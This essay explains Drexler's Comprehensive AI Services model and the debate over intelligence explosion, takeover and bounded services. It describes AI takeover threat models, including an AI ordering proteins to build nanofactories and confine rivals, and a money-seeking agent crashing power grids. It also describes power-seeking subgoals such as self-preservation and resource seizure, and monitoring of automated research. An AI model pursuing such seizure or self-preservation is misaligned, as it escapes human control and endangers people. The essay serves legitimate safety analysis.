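# Comprehensive AI services: fast capability growth without a unified agent

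## Fast growth, a single agent and a decisive lead are separate claims

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could come to outperform people at every task without any single machine that plans and acts as a unit. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the picture that most writers on the dangers of advanced AI had in mind at the time, in which a single system improves itself, surpasses human ability and takes control of the world. Drexler accepted that capabilities could grow fast but rejected the assumption that this requires a single agent.

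### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea begins with the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) pointed out that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. He expected an "explosion" after that, ending in either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

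The better-known version came a few years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and had no doubt it would follow. He also wanted it to happen. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

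The argument leaves open how fast the improvement would be. If each round takes ten years, or if every gain makes the next one much harder to find, "explosion" is the wrong word. The argument also leaves open who or what does the designing. It could be a machine that rewrites itself, a machine that builds other machines, or a large collection of machines that each do one part of the design work.

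### The takeover scenario

Later writers filled those gaps with a scenario about a single machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. To show why the answer matters, he used the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, which is roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium gives rise to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1, though the speed depends on the details. In the first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

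Yudkowsky used the uranium numbers to illustrate three possible futures, not to prove anything about minds. If returns on intelligence are poor (*k* below 1), self-improvement dies out because each gain is much harder to achieve than the last. If they are slightly better than break-even, AI feeds into the world economy and growth speeds up gradually. If they are very high, the first system to earn sustained returns can improve itself quickly by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

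His illustration of that last case has become the standard one. The system gets smart enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the results to build molecular factories, and uses those to build much faster processors. Even if the nearest competitor was only seven days behind when this began, it is now far behind technologically, and the leading system can shut down or confine any rival. The colloquial names for this are "hard takeoff" and "FOOM".

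The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the scenario a more systematic treatment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, set out his model of growth in *Superintelligence 6*:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, until what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the system's own actions become the main source of its further improvement. If recalcitrance then stays constant and the system supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, the equation gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

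*Takeoff speed* refers to how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom distinguished between slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days) takeoffs. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but didn't rule out a slow one.

In her summary, Grace doubts that a single project would reach the crossover soon, and she uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search 10% faster, its own staff benefit too, but they search the web for perhaps a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5% of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is weak, and it only gets strong once a project supplies most of what it needs for its own work, which almost no project does.

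The last part of the scenario is power, and Bostrom's term for the kind that matters here is *decisive strategic advantage*. When Katja Grace (2014) opened his chapter on it for discussion in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant gave the book's definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor that gets such an advantage and uses it to hold ultimate power is a *singleton*. A world is *unipolar* if power ends up with one actor and *multipolar* if several share it.

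### Taking the scenario apart

Put together, the takeover scenario makes three claims:

- AI improves very fast once it reaches roughly human level.
- One agent does the improving, namely the system that is itself getting smarter.
- That agent gains a decisive lead over everyone else.

Growth can be very fast without a self-improving agent, even though each claim seems to lead to the next when they are told as a story. The numerator in Bostrom's equation is effort, and the equation works the same way whether that effort comes from one machine working on itself or from ten thousand separate tools that researchers use to build the next ten thousand. If the tools make the effort grow, intelligence takes off.

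Fast growth doesn't determine who gets the power either. Grace noted in the same discussion that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part, argued that a single project would struggle to get ahead of everyone else. If a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project might steal what it could not produce. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force.

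It is less clear whether a decisive lead requires fast growth. According to an anonymous blog's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought growth would most probably be exponential after the crossover, and that this raises the chance of the leading project getting a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very rapid change could produce such a lead, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. They disagree about how likely a decisive lead is without very rapid change, which makes sense only if speed and dominance are distinct.

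Yudkowsky saw this too. He sketched two extremes. In an "extremely local" takeoff a few secretive projects work on incompatible designs, and one of them runs away from the rest. In an "extremely global" one, many AI systems trade improvements with each other, laggards catch up cheaply, and no single part of the economy can take off by itself. He wrote that these extremes differ along many dimensions that might not go together. He nevertheless expected something close to the local extreme, because he thought high enough returns would override everything else. If a simple trick delivered superintelligence five seconds after someone found it, the runner-up would hardly find it within the same five seconds. (He called that example too extreme even for him to believe.)

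It's a good argument, but it connects speed only to the lead, not to a single agent. A company that owned a large set of separate research tools and found the trick five seconds before its competitors would win in the same way. Yudkowsky's other reason for expecting one agent, which he was less sure of, was that the AI designs of his day were too different to share improvements easily. The economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent in this debate, had argued that designs would become more alike, and the quick progress of open-source chess programs had partly persuaded Yudkowsky.

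Robin Hanson rejects the claims of a single agent and a decisive lead, and he also rejects fast growth, or at least the sudden version of it. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) restates his long-held view that one small system is unlikely to race ahead, since innovation rarely arrives in lumps that big. People often call his view "gradual", which can mislead. As Yudkowsky reports it, Hanson expected AI to shift the world economy smoothly to a doubling time of between a month and a year, which would be unprecedented. The change is gradual in that there is no jump and the whole economy moves together.

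| View | How fast does AI improve? | Does one agent do the improving? | Who gets a decisive lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Probably fast: minutes to years | Yes | Probably the agent that improves itself |
| Hanson | Gradually, though up to very high growth rates | No, the whole economy does | Probably nobody |
| Drexler | Possibly explosively, with no rate predicted | No, many separate services do | Perhaps nobody, perhaps whoever owns the best services |

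### Drexler's report

Drexler developed the position in that last row through documents he circulated online between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to arguments among AI safety researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published them together as *Reframing superintelligence*, which the university's record dates to January 2019. Its forty numbered sections overlap a good deal and vary in terminology, and Drexler apologises for this in the preface. Several sections reply directly to Bostrom. The debate it started is still going, and the LessWrong forum's topic page, *AI Services (CAIS)*, lists posts from the month of publication up to a reading guide of January 2026.

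On Drexler's account, developers gradually automate the many tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms and testing the results, and each newly automated task helps them automate others. This produces a growing stock of AI services, meaning systems that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Some of these services develop new ones. Once the stock can produce a service for any task, it has everything people wanted from artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though no system in it has general abilities and open-ended goals of its own. Someone could still use the stock to build what Drexler calls an AGI agent, a unified agent that also modifies itself. But such an agent would be a product of advanced AI, and developers wouldn't need it to reach that stage.

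In his well-known work on nanotechnology, Drexler had replaced the idea of tiny robots that copy themselves with the idea of very small factories. Peter McCluskey, a reviewer whom Hanson quotes, saw Drexler doing the same thing here, taking the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement while keeping the recursion.

Drexler accepted Good's intelligence explosion as a general and plausible idea, so his services model is not a forecast of slow, orderly progress. He objected only to people identifying the explosion with one particular and risky way of bringing it about. He thought this mistake had made some people complacent, because they assumed an explosion required a machine that could redesign itself and saw no such machine coming. On his account, the processes that could produce an explosion were already under way.

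He gave no rate for it, though. He wrote that the model needs no assumption about how fast developers automate research tasks, or in what order. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", and in another section he described a possible pace of development with "no obvious limits". Both statements fit the model. Because it is compatible with any speed, the speed of progress is not evidence for or against it. Evidence about the form that progress takes could count against it, for instance if a single integrated system turned out to do research much better than a collection of tools.

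The absence of a unified agent doesn't imply that power will be spread out, and Drexler never claimed it did. He found it hard to imagine a single AI system with more capability than the rest of the world outside it, but a company or state could own thousands of separate services and keep them to itself. Drexler wrote that steeply accelerating progress, if proprietary tools drive it, could open wide gaps between competing groups and in effect concentrate strong capabilities in a leader, and that such gaps could bring decisive strategic advantages.

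To keep the two issues apart, Drexler distinguished "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards, and any number of actors can have it at once. Bostrom's term "superpower" applies only to an actor whose ability in some strategic field substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one actor can hold a given superpower. Anyone who used superintelligent services would have supercapabilities. Whether they also had a superpower would depend on how far ahead they were and on what everyone else had. Drexler thought the research tasks, and the way developers automate them, could look much the same whether there was one owner or hundreds.

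## What separates a bounded service from an agent

Drexler's model depends on a real difference between the services and the unified agent they are supposed to make unnecessary. For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated, or another program that needs a label for an image. The LessWrong page *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts services with an agentic AGI, which carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

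The bounds on a service's result, resources and time give three things to check in any system:

- Task: the job has an end, and past that point more effort doesn't count as doing it better.
- Resources: the system works with the computing power, money and access that someone has given it.
- Time: the system stops when the job is done, and does nothing for the sake of what happens later.

Drexler distinguishes a bounded service from an agent by what the system does, regardless of its intelligence, knowledge or inner workings. He borrowed this approach from software engineering, where programmers describe a component by what it does and how to call it, so that they can rewrite its internals without affecting the rest of the program. He starts with a behaviour and asks what could produce it, rather than trying to predict how a given machine will behave.

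A service can have an agent inside it, and Drexler counts stable, task-oriented agents among the services. A service can also run on a very general system. A June 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, has the subtitle "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". But he doesn't call everything a service. He thinks an autonomous system that serves no outside client is better described in terms of goals and utility.

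### Vast knowledge, narrow job

Drexler's main example is machine translation. By the time he wrote, Google had trained a neural translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, then trained a single model to handle 12 language pairs. That model had 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), no more than a model for one pair, and its performance came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar internal patterns, which Drexler took as a sign that the system represented meaning more or less independently of language.

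Better translation requires more knowledge. A translator of novels has to understand people's motives, and a translator of textbooks needs to know some chemistry. Drexler expected developers to have strong incentives to give translation systems this knowledge, up to a superhuman level, and he saw no danger in that by itself. However much the system knows, its job is to take in text and return text. If its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, the training penalizes any computation unrelated to the sentence it is translating. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a 2019 discussion of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander imagined a superintelligent Google Translate that knows hundreds of languages and handles multilingual puns with ease, but is still a translation app.

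Developers built translation systems without formally defining translation. The training data, the objective and the limits on computing resources specify the task well enough in practice. A bounded service would be much less useful if someone had to define its bounds formally first.

The example proves that broad knowledge and a narrow job can go together, but not that they usually do. Drexler called it an open question how many tasks are like this. Translation is about as favourable a case as he could have picked, because the whole input arrives at the start, the output is text, and the system doesn't have to act in the world in between.

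### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. Drexler thought that discussions of superintelligence had confused these two meanings. I. J. Good, for instance, defined an ultraintelligent machine only by what it can do.

Learning and the ability to solve problems are hard to separate in people, but it's possible in principle. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant engineer who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or an injury. She could still solve hard problems, and nobody would deny that she was intelligent. Software developers routinely separate the two by training a system, freezing it and releasing it, and each released version can stay unchanged.

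The same goes for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a training algorithm strengthens whatever scores well. The score, or "reward", is a signal for the training algorithm. After training, the program runs without receiving any reward, so it's misleading to picture it as wanting more.

Drexler also separated development from use. A system that translates documents does not need to contain the machinery for building translation systems. That machinery can run elsewhere, with far more computing power and data than any single job would justify, and its operators can test each new version before release. On his account, the builders are themselves bounded services, whose job ends when they deliver a working system.

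There is an economic reason to expect this separation, at least for systems that people use in large numbers. If *N* self-driving cars send their experience to one development centre, they collect a given amount of driving in 1/*N* of the time a single car would need, and the training cost per car is 1/*N* as much. If the developers promptly fix the cause of every new error, the chance that any particular car runs into a particular error is at most about 1/*N*. A car that learned only from its own trips would improve more slowly.

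*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his essays, names a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one cornerstone of his thinking. That rejection is central to his distinction between a service and an agent. A person who learns a trade also picks up memories, habits and ambitions, but Drexler argues that engineers can build the skill into an AI system without the rest.

Advanced AI services may not have the bounds that Drexler predicts. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected on his blog Thinking Complete (2019) that many machine learning researchers expect to reach superhuman AI through open-ended training of agents in simulated worlds, much as evolution and childhood shaped people through fairly unconstrained contact with the real world. He wrote that these agents would lack those bounds even if someone then used them as "services". Drexler answered that open-ended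 training can produce skills for bounded tasks and that human-like skills don't imply human-like goals, though he granted that such training carries its own risks. Freezing a system stops further learning, but the system keeps any goals of its own that it acquired in training.

Drexler is also careful on this point in the more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his newsletter from around the turn of 2026. (He had Anthropic's Claude summarise the series, then steered and edited the result.) He reduces the pattern to "train, then deploy" and says that developers can maintain it "wherever it is useful". He claims only that this is possible, so some developers may still find something else more useful.

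### Why intelligence doesn't bring open-ended goals with it

Two ideas from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* support the fear that a machine would seek power. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning, since it means a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless goal. The *instrumental convergence* thesis is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way. Bostrom listed five: self-preservation, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

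Drexler used the first idea to argue against the second. If high intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with the goal of translating this sentence within one second. A system with that goal gains nothing from surviving until next year or buying a data centre. Both would waste resources, so developers who train for efficiency would train such tendencies out. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report on his blog Bayesian Investor, described building such bounded systems as ordinary software engineering, in which each component's goal covers only a specific output and doesn't need to extend over large parts of space and time.

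Bostrom himself limited his argument to agents whose final goals are about the future. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise present the argument for dangerous power-seeking as holding under certain assumptions. Drexler pointed out how much useful work falls outside those assumptions. He found it difficult to name a bounded human goal that another kind of system would serve better than a bounded service.

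A narrow task alone doesn't make a system a bounded service. Chess is as narrow a task as translation, but around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked to Drexler that a machine whose only aim was to play the best possible game of chess might try to turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. An ordinary chess program is harmless because it runs on the hardware it has and must move before its clock runs out.

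So the safety of a bounded service depends largely on its limits on time and resources. Critics of the services model asked what a service would do if it noticed that it could do its bounded task better by seizing more resources. One defender replied that it would seize them, but hoped that it would have no way to acquire and use many before its deadline. That seems safe enough if the system has one second, but less so if it has a month.

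Drexler expected something that looks like Bostrom's five subgoals to appear across the whole economy. He called these tendencies *tropisms*, the biological term for movements like a plant's growth towards light. Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves because a car that crashes does its job badly, whereas missiles are built to destroy themselves. AI systems acquire resources because customers pay for useful systems, or because criminals use them to steal. He compared talk of a superintelligent "will" behind these tendencies to talk of an ecosystem's will, which is perhaps a useful perspective but not literally true. Whether a group of services could still come to act as one agent is a separate question.

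Drexler has kept to this position while stating the opposing case more fully. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* grants that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves, and might get around constraints. But he disputes that high capability requires such goals. In November 2025 he titled an essay "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", and the later overview acknowledges that the title drops important qualifiers.

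### Rationality is a weak condition

There is a more mathematical route to the same fear. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few reasonable conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome:

*expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)*

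One of the conditions is that preferences mustn't run in a circle. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea breaks it, and no set of numbers assigned to the drinks can represent those choices. A superintelligent system would presumably avoid such mistakes, which can make it seem that the system must be a utility maximiser like the agent in the takeover scenario.

Drexler replied that the conditions are very easy to meet. To break them, a system has to make choices that no utility function could explain, and a system that acts only once can't do that. If it picks option A, a utility function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to everything else makes the choice rational. A system that never acts also meets the conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally. A fixed translation program that handles each sentence separately meets them trivially, however intelligent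 it is.

The theorem doesn't specify what the utility function covers, which could be one sentence or the entire future. Defenders of the services model are therefore willing to call services rational. The danger comes from how much the function covers, which rationality doesn't determine.

I think it's a sound reply to a bad argument, but it doesn't show that any particular system is safe. It is also weaker for systems that make thousands of connected choices, because those choices can be consistent or inconsistent, and a long-term goal could make them consistent.

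### Five cases

The three bounds are easier to judge on particular systems.

| System | Task | Resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Self-driving car | Holds for each trip, loosely | Holds | Holds |
| Coding system that works for days on one request | Holds if the request has a clear finish | Depends on limits that someone sets | Holds, but the limit is long |
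| Assistant with lasting memory | Holds for each request | Holds for each request | Fails across requests |
| Program told to make money | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The translator passes everywhere. The one thing without a limit is its knowledge, and knowledge isn't one of the bounds.

A self-driving car plans and acts in the physical world, and Drexler readily calls it an agent. It is still a service, because the passenger picks the destination and the job ends on arrival. Its task is less tightly bounded than the translator's, since "drive there safely" covers situations that nobody can list in advance. Drexler notes that a system trained only on roads may fail to model a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. This is a serious safety problem, but it is one of competence and gives the car no reason to seek more power.

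The coding system is harder to classify. Its task might have a clear end, such as fixing a bug so that certain tests pass, or be open-ended, such as improving the software. Over several days the system makes a long series of connected choices, so the point about acting once no longer applies. Bostrom's subgoals would also be of some use to it, since it can't finish if someone shuts it down on the second day, and more computing power might help it finish sooner. Drexler now holds that completing an assignment "on time and budget" is not an open-ended objective, and that optimising such work means using fewer resources. This is right only if there is an actual budget, and a system with broad access to the internet and to its owner's accounts may have no firm one.

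Ngo doubted that developers could always split the work into short, separate pieces, arguing that many complex tasks don't divide easily. His example was writing his own post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time.

Each request to the assistant may be as bounded as a translation, but memory connects them. What the assistant did in March affects what it does in June, even if its developers never change the underlying model, so learning and competence become less clearly separate. After a year of use, the customer has a slightly different system from the one the developers tested and released. A system with a long-term goal would need some way to carry it from one day to the next, and lasting memory is one way to do that, although memory, such as a record of someone's dietary preferences, doesn't supply the goal.

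A program told to make money isn't a bounded service, because its goal has no upper limit or end date and it can spend what it earns on earning more. Drexler wrote that people may well build such agents and that they present "particularly difficult problems". In one of his examples, developers give a reinforcement learning system full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's share price will fall, then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Alexander's Slate Star Codex review relays a related worry that AI services will naturally be better at clear objectives like profit than at vague ones like socially responsible conduct, and that this would strengthen some of the worst tendencies in society. Alexander adds that Drexler's report doesn't discuss this specifically, but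 that it fits the spirit of Drexler's concerns.

If the owner asks the program to turn £1,000 into £2,000 by Friday and then stop, the task nominally has all three bounds again, but the program could still do it by crashing the power grid. Bounds reduce how much a system has reason to take and how long it has reason to keep going, but they don't guarantee that it will use acceptable means.

### Is "service" too vague?

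Ngo also worried that Drexler had replaced one fuzzy concept, AGI, with another, "service". He thought the term made sense for the AI of 2019 but might not for much more powerful technology. Another critic, commenting on Ngo's post, argued that "service" covers everything from image classifiers to strategic planners and AI researchers, and that the later items on that list shade into AGI. The critic considered AGI a fairly crisp idea by comparison, meaning something that approximates a maximiser of expected utility.

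A defender of Drexler answered that this definition is empty if taken literally, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Drexler makes the same point about rationality. The critics presumably mean a system that pursues long-term goals, but the defender didn't know how to make that precise. He conceded that it was only slightly more precise than "service". Ngo didn't want utility maximisation in the definition of AGI. He considered it an open empirical question whether the first system that can do everything will behave that way.

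Both sides are right that the other's term is vague, but vagueness is a bigger problem for Drexler because his model is partly a prediction. If a classifier and an AI chief executive both count as services, almost any future would confirm the prediction. A 2026 issue of Import AI, the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is headlined "My agents are working. Are yours?", yet in it Clark credits Drexler with having seen before ChatGPT that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a bunch of services and not as an inscrutable independent agent.

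The three bounds make the prediction easier to test, because one can check whether a product's job has an end, who controls its budget, and whether anything carries over to the next job. If most of the important work went to systems with standing goals and no fixed budget, that would count against Drexler's prediction, whatever their makers called them.

Drexler writes in his report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, or between agents and non-agents in general. This concession weakens his case, because a developer could start with a bounded assistant, add memory because customers like it, then a spending account, then a standing instruction to look after the customer's interests. Each step is small and useful, and the product doesn't obviously stop being a service at any of them. Drexler proposed that some researchers work out how to design stable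 and transparent services, while others use theories of agents to learn which combinations of services might start to behave like an agent.

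## How AI can speed up AI research without a self-improving system

In Drexler's model, AI capabilities grow quickly because AI services build other services. How quickly they can grow depends on how much of AI research the services can automate.

### If AI can do any task, it can do AI research

Drexler wrote the argument out as a short deduction:

- By hypothesis, advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a bit at a time.
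- The tasks in AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
- Therefore advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up all the tasks in AI research.

Drexler (2019) was blunter in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, where he described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the hypothesis about all human tasks. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to choose a research question worth a year's effort can reject that hypothesis, and the deduction gives them no reason to change their mind. Drexler wrote the argument for people who already expected a machine to outdo humans at everything. They can't easily reject the hypothesis, because if one machine could learn to do all of AI research, then AI could do each part of it.

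It's less obvious that AI that can do each research task can do research as a whole. Some of the work doesn't belong to any one task, such as noticing that an odd test result undermines a design choice from three months ago. Drexler's answer was that research tasks are loosely coupled and none of them needs universal competence. A chip designer doesn't have to know how to write a benchmark, and the research community functions without anyone who can do every task. That's true, but everyone in that community has general human abilities, so its success is weak evidence that narrow tools could do the same.

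Drexler also argued that ordinary research would already have sped up by the time anyone built a self-improving agent. In the takeover scenario, the machine gets good at improving AI before it gets good at seizing control, because it becomes so capable by improving itself. So for a period, developers must have a system that is excellent at AI development and not yet dangerous. Drexler expected them to use it as they had used its weaker predecessors, on particular jobs in their existing research. They could instead seal it off and let it improve itself, but they would lose the chance to test and replace the parts separately, and the sealed system would still need all the same parts. The argument depends on the abilities arriving in that order, which is plausible for a tool that only designs algorithms and less so for a model that learns programming along with everything else.

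Drexler could point to a few early programs, built by 2017, that searched for good training settings, better learning rules and better network designs. People still had to define what each program searched through, but he thought even narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a company wants a better version of its AI model for writing code. Its researchers use the current model to write thousands of variants of a training algorithm, and a search program keeps the variants that reach the same score with less computing. Another tool rearranges part of a chip's circuitry. Engineers check that the circuit still gives the right answers, and the finished chip does the same training for less money. The company then trains a new model with the new algorithm and, once they arrive, the new chips. Testing programs compare it with the old model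 and look for tasks it does worse. If it passes, the researchers start using it to write code, and the next search finds a better training algorithm than the last.

The company's collection of tools improved, but the old model is the same file it was at the start. The company could have deleted it as soon as the new one was ready. Drexler's phrase for this process is "stable systems build stable systems". The builder is itself a product of research, and no single step in the process is "self"-improvement.

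Some parts of the loop take longer than others. A search over algorithms might take days, while a chip has to be manufactured. A company could therefore repeat the software part many times before the hardware part produces anything.

People can do any of the jobs in this process, and Drexler thought their share of the work would shrink gradually. He expected them to move from technical work towards describing what they want and judging the results. The process counts as recursive long before people leave it, because recursion only requires that better tools increase the progress made per hour of human work.

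### Why human review can stay outside the inner loop

If people slow down the AI research loop, a company that removes them from it will get ahead of one that doesn't. Critics therefore worried that competition would push developers to give up human oversight. Drexler replied that they were treating two different kinds of work as the same.

Basic research produces components such as algorithms, network designs, training methods and tools for more research. Application development turns these components into products that act in the world, like a self-driving car or a medical adviser. Only basic research feeds back into itself, so it forms the fast inner loop. A new training algorithm doesn't affect anyone until someone builds a product with it. A slow safety review of a self-driving car doesn't delay the search for better algorithms, and the car's makers need to consult people anyway to make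 a good product.

Drexler also distinguished between things people might do in research:

- Participation means doing some of the work inside the loop, so the next step may have to wait for a person.
- Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for instance by trying out new components in real applications and sending the scores back.
- Monitoring means watching where information and computing power go, and what the new components can do, so that someone can step in.

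Human participation in the research loop can cause delays. But people can guide and monitor the research from alongside the loop, so on this account a company can do both while running basic research at full speed.

The distinction is useful, but he said explicitly that he wasn't discussing the hard part, which is what kinds of misbehaviour monitors should look for and how they should intervene. If the loop runs a thousand times between reviews, the reviewers see the thousandth result, and later rounds may already depend on something that went wrong in the tenth. Reviewers can ask for a pause to work out what happened, but then monitoring causes delays too.

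The inner loop may also have more contact with the world than Drexler assumed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave their research agents a virtual machine, a computing budget and full access to the open web. Researchers of all kinds need these resources, but a system with web access can affect people outside the laboratory while it is still doing basic research, before anyone has built an application to review.

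### How much faster?

Suppose a share *f* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. The work that the extra processors can't speed up limits the gain.

| Share of the work automated | Tools 10 times faster | Tools 100 times faster | Tools infinitely fast |
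|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If tools work 100 times faster than people, automating 90% of the work makes research about 9 times faster, and automating 99% makes it about 50 times faster. Automating the last few percent therefore increases research speed more than automating all the rest.

The formula treats research as a fixed list of jobs, but researchers would change the list. If code took almost no effort to write, they would choose projects that need a lot of it, and the old proportions would no longer apply. The formula also gives the speed-up from only one set of tools. It leaves out how the pace of research changes over time, as those tools help to build better ones and the easy discoveries run out.

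Economists have a model that includes both effects. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from it in their analysis of AI. It can take this form:

*(dA/dt) / A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)*

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level. Training a model as good as OpenAI's language model GPT-2 takes about 700 times less computing in 2026 than it did in 2019. The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*. *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much discoveries increase with effort, and it is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the discoveries. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as *A* grows. Bostrom's equation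 has the same shape, with *E^λ* as optimisation power and *A^β* as recalcitrance.

If effort stays fixed and *β* is above zero, growth slows as *A* rises. AI companies have avoided this by adding researchers and chips every year. With full automation, more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers. If *E* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate depends on *A^(λ−β)*, and progress accelerates if *λ* exceeds *β*.

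Small differences between *λ* and *β* matter a lot. If *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinitely many that follow take less than seven more years in total, though something outside the formula would obviously stop this. If *λ* falls short of *β* by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the automated laboratory gradually slows down.

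Past growth gives a rough estimate of *λ/β*. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra effort is making up for the extra difficulty, so *λ/β* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be roughly a tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1. That is on the dividing line, so the historical data don't show which case applies. They also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. With the same growth in effort, that would make the ratio about 2.

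Combining all research effort into one number hides a serious constraint, which is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automating the researchers doesn't produce more chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If AI researchers can learn more from fewer experiments, this constraint may not matter much. If they can't, millions of them will have to wait for the same chips. Two of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried in 2025 to estimate how far research labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

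The formula also leaves out data and any natural ceiling on efficiency. Like Bostrom's equation, it has no term for an agent, since effort counts the same no matter who or what supplies it. This supports Drexler's claim that recursion doesn't require an agent. But an agent might supply more effort than the tools could, so the formula doesn't support the stronger claim that an agent would add nothing.

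### AlphaEvolve, a bounded service in the loop

The clearest working example of Drexler's model is AlphaEvolve, a system for finding better computer programs that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a starting program, typically a naive solution, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains. The user typically also provides an evaluator, which is software that scores each candidate program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the search to natural selection. Language models change some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the good ones become the starting point for more changes.

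Google used AlphaEvolve on its own AI development. AlphaEvolve found a way to make one kernel, a small routine that runs repeatedly during training, 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also made FlashAttention, another widely used routine, up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google Cloud says that a better way of scheduling jobs, also found by AlphaEvolve, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also changed a circuit in Google's AI chips, and VentureBeat reported that the chip's designers checked the change before it went into an upcoming design.

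All these figures come from Google, but they are easier to believe than most claims about AI and research because a kernel's speed can be measured directly. There is also a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve relies on language models and a faster kernel makes the next one cheaper to train.

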